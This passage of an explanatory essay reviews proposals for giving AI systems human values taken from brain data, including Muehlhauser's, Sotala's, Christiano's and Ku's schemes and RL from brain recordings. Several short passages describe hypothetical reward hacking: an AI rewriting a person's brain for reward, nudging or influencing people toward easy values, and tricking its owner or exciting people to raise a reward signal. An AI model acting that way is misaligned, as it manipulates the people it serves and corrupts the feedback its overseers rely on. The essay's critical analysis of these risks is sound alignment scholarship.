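If a brain signal rose in a straight line with ratings, the same objection would apply as to the data on leaving jobs, because the signal and the ratings might both be related to the feeling by the same curve. Trade-offs over time, which Kahneman and colleagues used to define total utility, are more promising. Suppose that 5 is neutral and that Ana finds an hour at 6 exactly as good as 20 minutes at 8. The feeling at 8 must then be three times as far above neutral as the feeling at 6, as it would be if the steps on the rating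 scale were equal. If ten minutes at 8 were enough, the feeling at 8 would be six times as far above neutral. The method assumes that Ana can judge durations, which people are known to neglect in memory, and that the value of each minute doesn't depend on the others.

### Comparing pleasure in two brains

At best, all these methods put Ana's feelings on one scale and Ben's on another. Adding their pleasures together, as Bentham wanted, requires a common unit. A perfect scanner would remove the differences in blood flow that make BOLD signals hard to compare, but we would still need to know whether equal activity in the same neurons means equal pleasure.

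The best argument for comparing brains starts from an extreme case. If Ben's brain were an exact physical copy of Ana's, in the same state, almost everyone would expect him to feel what she feels. If small physical differences usually make small differences to feeling, then people with similar brains in similar states should feel similar things. Jevons argued that nobody could discover that one mind was a thousand times more susceptible than another. Anyone who believes that feelings depend on the brain can reply that the two brains would have to differ somewhere, and that a perfect scanner would find the difference.

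The economist John Harsanyi defended a version of this reasoning for everyday comparisons. He argued that when two people behave alike and have similar bodies and backgrounds, it is reasonable to assume that they feel alike unless there is evidence of a difference. Lionel Robbins had held in the 1930s that no observation could test such comparisons, so they had no place in economic science. Harsanyi's assumption cannot be checked from outside, but neither can the assumption that other people have feelings at all, which few economists doubt.

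The argument weakens as brains become less alike, because someone must decide which differences matter. The next table gives invented figures for a region that produces pleasure.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the region | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Average impulses per second in each neuron | 20 | 15 |
| Total impulses per second | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Highest average rate the region ever reaches | 50 | 25 |
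| Current rate as a share of the highest | 40% | 60% |

Ana feels more pleasure than Ben if pleasure depends on the average rate, but Ben feels more if it depends on the total or the share of the maximum. More accurate recordings would not show which measure is right. Ratings would not show this either, because Ana and Ben could both answer 7 while using the scale differently.

Using the share of the maximum means assuming that everyone's best moments are equally good. This treats people equally in one sense, but it would count the best moments of someone with severe depression as complete bliss even if they were barely pleasant. Using the total implies that people with more neurons in the region have greater pleasures, so a policy that maximised happiness would favour them. Researchers might find reasons to prefer one rule by studying one person at a time. If an injury destroyed half of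 the neurons in Ana's region, left the others firing as before and, by her account, halved her pleasure, that would favour the total over the average rate. The total would also have halved, while the average rate of the surviving neurons would not have changed. Researchers would still have to assume that the rule that fits changes in Ana's pleasure also fits comparisons between her and Ben.

In 1970 Amartya Sen showed that a sum of utilities can favour one option even if the exchange rate between people's units is known only within limits. Suppose a concert ticket would give Ana 6 units of pleasure on her scale and Ben 2 on his, and their brains are so similar that it is unreasonable to think either unit is more than twice the other. Ben's gain is then worth at most 4 of Ana's units, so the ticket would give her more pleasure. If Ben would gain 4 units instead, they could be worth anything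 from 2 to 8 of Ana's, and the comparison would not settle who should get the ticket.

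## Proposals to give AI systems human values taken from brain data

An AI system that acts for people needs some account of what they want, and it can't infer one from their behaviour without assumptions about how they make decisions. Several AI researchers have therefore proposed using knowledge of the brain. Some proposals need only a theory of how the brain makes choices, while others need a complete model of the brain.

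### A hidden utility function

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, suggested in a blog post that people might have a consistent utility function after all. Muehlhauser relied on work by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, who distinguishes three brain systems that assign values to options. The model-based system works out the consequences of each action from knowledge of cause and effect. The model-free system learns and stores a value for each action from past rewards, but does not record what the rewards were. The Pavlovian system produces built-in reactions, such as approaching food and withdrawing from pain.

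If a rat has learned to press a lever for cheese worth 10, and then discovers that the cheese is poisoned and worth −20, its model-based system immediately values pressing the lever at −20. Its model-free system keeps the value at 10 until the rat presses the lever again and experiences the bad outcome. Pavlovian reactions can be just as slow to change. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger made a food cup move away from chicks that approached it and towards chicks that retreated, and the chicks kept approaching.

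Muehlhauser's idea was that people choose inconsistently because these systems disagree. The next table gives invented values for Ana's evening.

| System | Phone game | Calling a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 3 | 5 |
| Model-free | 7 | 4 |
| Pavlovian | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 4 |

If the three systems count equally, Ana plays the game. If researchers could measure each system separately and keep only the model-based values, they would conclude that she would rather call her friend. Muehlhauser was inclined to treat the model-based values, suitably extrapolated, as a person's real values. He tended to see the other two systems as shortcuts that evolved because they need less computation. But he admitted that nobody knew how the systems combine, or whether the model-based one has a consistent utility function.

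The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was suspicious of keeping only the system with a consistent utility function, because he expected someone to point out afterwards that love and friendship had been in the two discarded systems. If Ana's urge to comfort a crying child is a Pavlovian reaction, an AI that ignored such reactions would miss something she cares about. The idea still sounded to Yudkowsky like the right answer, and would make it much easier to carry out his own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI does what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

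Readers of the post raised other objections. One argued that evolution shaped only the combined output of the three systems, so there is no reason to trust any of them alone. Another feared that people wouldn't enjoy the world they would choose when planning, because much of their fun comes from instinct and habit. Muehlhauser replied that people would, on reflection, want to redesign their minds so that they enjoyed getting what they wanted. The AI's task would then be much larger, since it would have to change people as well as serve them.

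Several readers doubted that the systems are separate, and the Dead Sea salt experiment supports their doubt. The rats' attraction to the salt lever was a reaction to a cue, as in the Pavlovian system, yet it changed at once when their bodies needed salt, as a model-based value would. Researchers trying to isolate the model-based system would have to decide which system that reaction belongs to.

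In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) used neuroeconomics to argue more cautiously that human values are complex and difficult to specify. They recommended theories of ideal preference, which define a person's good as what the person would want under better conditions for thinking. On these theories, the values now in Ana's brain are a starting point for working out her good.

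### Values as feelings attached to concepts

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Kaj Sotala, 2016) looks for values in what people feel about things. Sotala argues that a utility function fitted to choices misses too much because it treats preferences as a black box. In one test, children see a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and know that they will get the treats on the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five. Fitting a utility function to their choices would imply that they prefer fewer treats.

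Sotala starts from the value function of reinforcement learning, which scores a situation by the rewards likely to follow from it. Suppose someone attacks Ana on a street, an event worth −10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bus stop before that street gets a value of −9 and the bus ride to it −8.1. Fear spreads in a similar way, from the place of an attack to whatever leads there. Sotala therefore suggests that the brain stores at least part of its value function as affect, the good or bad feeling attached to a concept. Sotala defines human values as concepts that cover situations in which people have been rewarded, and that people have come to value for their own sake.

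An AI using this definition would identify what a person finds rewarding, map the feelings attached to the person's concepts, and rank possible outcomes accordingly. If it was unsure about some future, it would estimate how much reward the person would get from living in it. The danger is that the AI could produce the most reward by rewriting the person's brain. To prevent this, Sotala would have the AI judge its own actions by the same values. If the person would hate the idea of an AI rewriting their brain, the AI would not be allowed to do it.

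People can want something without liking it, so Sotala had to choose which of the two to base values on. Sotala chose liking, on the intuition that wanting without liking is closer to compulsion, but calls this a preliminary conjecture. This choice would work well for someone who keeps playing a phone game without enjoying it. It is less obviously right for someone who looks after a sick parent and enjoys none of it, unless the good feeling attached to the idea of being a loyal child also counts as liking.

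The definition also doesn't guarantee a single answer. Sotala expects that a person's conflicting values could settle in several ways, depending on which dilemmas the person thinks about first. An AI might then nudge people towards whichever values are easiest to satisfy, if their current values allow it. Sotala concedes that the theory is not yet specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires. An AI that drew its map of feelings from brain scans would have a further problem, because Lee and colleagues' valence decoder barely predicted new people's ratings.

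### Defining a goal by what a model of a person would conclude

Paul Christiano, who later helped develop the standard method of training language models on human ratings, proposed using brain data without looking for values in it. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), published on the blog Ordinary Ideas on 21 April of that year, he defined a goal for an AI in four steps:

1. Researchers collect detailed data about one person.
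2. They define a virtual person as the simplest mathematical system that fits the data.
3. They describe an imaginary environment in which the virtual person can think for as long as necessary. According to *Superintelligence 21*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, this includes enormous computing power and the ability to make virtual copies.
4. They define U as the utility function that the virtual person would finally report, and build an AI to maximise U.

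An AI could reason about U without anyone running this thought experiment. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post critical of the idea, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). That number has an exact definition, although no computer could count so many primes. Mathematicians still know, for instance, that roughly one in 9 × 10^29 of the numbers below that limit is prime. Similarly, an AI could work out that the virtual person would almost certainly object to killing everyone, long before it knew the rest of U.

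The proposal does not require separating Ana's preferences from her mistakes. If she takes tea when she would rather have coffee, the virtual Ana can say so after thinking about it. This replaces one normative assumption with another, that her conclusions under these conditions are what count. Its predictions are also hard to check. Data from Ana's ordinary life can show whether the model predicts her ordinary behaviour, but not whether it would still think like her after centuries alone with a computer.

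Christiano had already described a problem with the second step in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011). If the universe follows simple laws, the shortest program that reproduces Ana's behaviour may simulate the whole universe and locate her within it. That program would contain no separate Ana to place in an imaginary room. Or if a far more powerful agent were simulating her, the shortest program might describe that agent instead. Better brain data would not remove either problem, because both programs could fit the data perfectly.

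*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the remaining choices contain hidden ethical decisions. Hunger makes people less charitable, which is a reason to leave it out of the model, but the capacity to be hungry may be part of why people sympathise with one another. Someone must also decide whose brain to use, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long. These decisions would matter less if almost anyone who thought for long enough would reach the same U. The post accepts that this is possible, but not that it is certain enough to stake the future on.

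If the virtual person reports a slightly wrong function, the AI will magnify the error by maximizing that function. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, half of the highest-scoring option's advantage will then come from error. If large errors are more common than large benefits, nearly all of the advantage may come from error.

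In online discussions of the proposal, some people worried that the AI might influence the virtual person, for example by giving them reasons to choose a U that is easy to maximise. One reply was that the virtual person should receive no information from the AI, at least at first. Others asked why philosophers shouldn't just try to answer the ethical questions themselves. The best answer is that they may not have time before someone builds a powerful AI. Christiano claimed that the proposal was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, but he did not consider it an adequate solution.

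### Deriving values from a complete model of the brain

June Ku's project, MetaEthical.AI, has the most demanding requirements for brain data. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of every adult brain in it. A causal model shows what would happen if something changed, so besides recording every neuron, researchers would need to know how each one would respond in situations that never occurred.

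The next stage finds the decision algorithm that each brain carries out, including its beliefs and preferences. Let f be a rule that translates a brain state b into a state of the algorithm. The translation must satisfy

f(next brain state after b) = next algorithm state after f(b).

For example, f might translate Ana's brain state as "believes that tea and coffee are available and prefers tea". The algorithm's next state is then "reaches for tea". Applying f to Ana's next brain state must give the same result.

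Many algorithms could pass this test, including the anti-rational tea-hater's. Ku therefore looks for an algorithm that also compresses the brain's workings well, has coherent beliefs and chooses sensible means to its ends. The last condition, which rules out the tea-hater, is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary. Ku describes it as charity towards the person. Too much charity would treat real mistakes as preferences, so Ku includes higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to value and how to decide.

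*New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019) explains how Ku gets from this algorithm to what a person would rationally want. The AI simulates every way the person might develop. It gives more weight to futures that are likely, that better satisfy the person's own standards for deciding, and in which the person has not changed for unrelated reasons. The figures below are invented and are based on the assumption that the AI multiplies the three scores.

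| Possible future Ana | Meets her own standards | Still the same Ana | Likelihood | Weight | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks carefully about her evenings | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.243 | Call |
| Plays more and more out of habit | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.144 | Game |
| Changes after a head injury | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | Game |

The call wins, although Ana is more likely to end up preferring the game. Finally, the AI translates each person's values into facts about the world so it can compare them, and combines everyone's values into a single compromise.

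Ku wrote all this as a computer program, which made vague ideas exact and let critics find specific faults. One reader noticed that the program only ranked outcomes, so it could not decide between a middling outcome and a coin flip between the best and the worst. Ku agreed that people's preferences would have to cover lotteries, as they do in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Another reader asked how the AI could tell a distortion from a real value, since what is a bias in one person may be a taste in another. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from following the person's own higher-order standards.

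That answer works only if people have such standards and those standards settle most questions. A commenter on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021) doubted this, suggesting that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings and on what earns them status. The commenter preferred Christiano's proposal because it assumes less about the nature of ethics. Ku's program is also far from usable. Ku says it is computable except for one measure of complexity, which an approximation could replace, but its running time would grow astronomically.

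### Training AI systems on brain recordings

Other researchers have tried using existing brain data. One group tested whether fMRI could improve a language model's moral judgment. They used scans from a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which people read short stories about moral, immoral and neutral acts and rated how moral each act was. The scans were already compressed, with activity across the brain reduced to 1,024 numbers.

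The researchers trained four fairly small language models on two tasks, either together or in turn. One task was to predict the brain activity that each story produced, and the other was to classify acts in ETHICS, a standard set of moral questions, as acceptable or not. If brain activity contains useful information about moral judgment, learning to predict that activity should improve a model's answers to the moral questions.

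After 450 training runs, the researchers found no consistent improvement over training on the moral questions alone. One model gained 2.5 percentage points on the ordinary test and 1 point on a harder one, but both gains were within the margin of error. The training also did not make the models more brain-like, since their internal activity predicted people's BOLD responses to new stories no better than before. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether more brain-like models would have better moral judgment.

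In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026), Maël Donoso of the company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies proposes something similar for much larger models. Developers now commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model learns to give answers that the second scores highly. Donoso would add brain recordings to this training and calls the method reinforcement learning from human brain.

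The argument for using brain data is that everything people write or say comes from brain activity, but much brain activity never leads to words or actions. Recordings might therefore contain information about values that ratings do not. Donoso suggests using fMRI to track activity in the ventral striatum, vmPFC, orbitofrontal cortex, amygdala and insula together. EEG is cheaper and portable, and Donoso thinks software might eventually predict fMRI signals from EEG data.

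The paper is theoretical, and the experiments it cites use signals much simpler than a judgment about which of two long answers is more honest. In several studies since 2010, researchers have used EEG responses to rewards and errors to train robots. If a person sees a robot arm move the wrong way, the brain's response to the mistake can serve as a penalty. A 2025 study used electrodes in the cingulate cortex to guide a model in a decision-making task. These results show that a machine can learn from brain signals, but Donoso rates the amount of existing research on valuation as low.

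The earlier evidence on choices suggests that scans would add little to ratings. Suppose a rating has an error of 1 and a scan has an independent error of 4.7, the upper estimate that Webb and colleagues reached for scans relative to the noise in choosing. The best weighted average of the two has an error of

1/√(1 + 1/4.7²) = 0.98,

an improvement of 2%. Asking a second, equally reliable person would reduce the error by 29%, to 1/√2 = 0.71, and would not require a scanner.

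Scans could be more useful if they corrected a bias that all raters share, such as the tendency to rate answers more highly when the answers agree with them. But being agreed with is also pleasant, so activity in reward regions might be biased towards flattery even more than ratings are. Donoso considers it an advantage that some of these brain responses are automatic and therefore more objective. Automatic responses may be harder to fake, but they are also what Muehlhauser wanted to set aside and what theories of ideal preference are meant to correct.

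Training a model to produce a brain signal also gives it an incentive to produce the signal by any means. *Superintelligence 21* illustrates this with an AI whose owner calls some of its actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner acts to get the owner to say the word as often as possible, even by trickery. A value learner treats the word as evidence about its actual goal, so tricking the owner doesn't help it reach that goal. The same problem arises when vmPFC activity replaces the word, since a chatbot that learned to excite people might score very well. To use the signal as evidence instead, developers would need a model of how it relates to what people value, which is what the proposal was supposed to help them learn.

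### Copying how brains learn values

Some researchers argue that evolution has given the human brain strong constraints that allow people to learn from a society and take part in it. If neuroscientists understood these constraints, developers could build similar ones into AI systems. The systems would then acquire values much as children do, and nobody would have to read a finished set of values from a brain scan. Byrnes's work on innate responses in the hypothalamus and brainstem has a similar aim.

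This approach avoids many of the measurement problems because it requires a general account of how brains learn, which researchers can develop partly from animals, rather than data on what a particular person prefers. Humans provide a working example, since most people come to care about others. However, some people with healthy brains are cruel, and many others behave well partly because they depend on their neighbours and fear punishment. An AI system with human-like motives and much more power than any person might lack those restraints.

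A reader raised a more general objection to Muehlhauser, that a description of how people come to value things does not determine what an AI ought to do. Muehlhauser replied that researchers should get the description right first and use it to answer ethical questions later. That order makes sense for facts that bear on the ethical question, such as whether a craving brings any pleasure. But researchers who study how children learn to care about others have already decided that caring is worth copying and that cruelty, which people also learn, is not.
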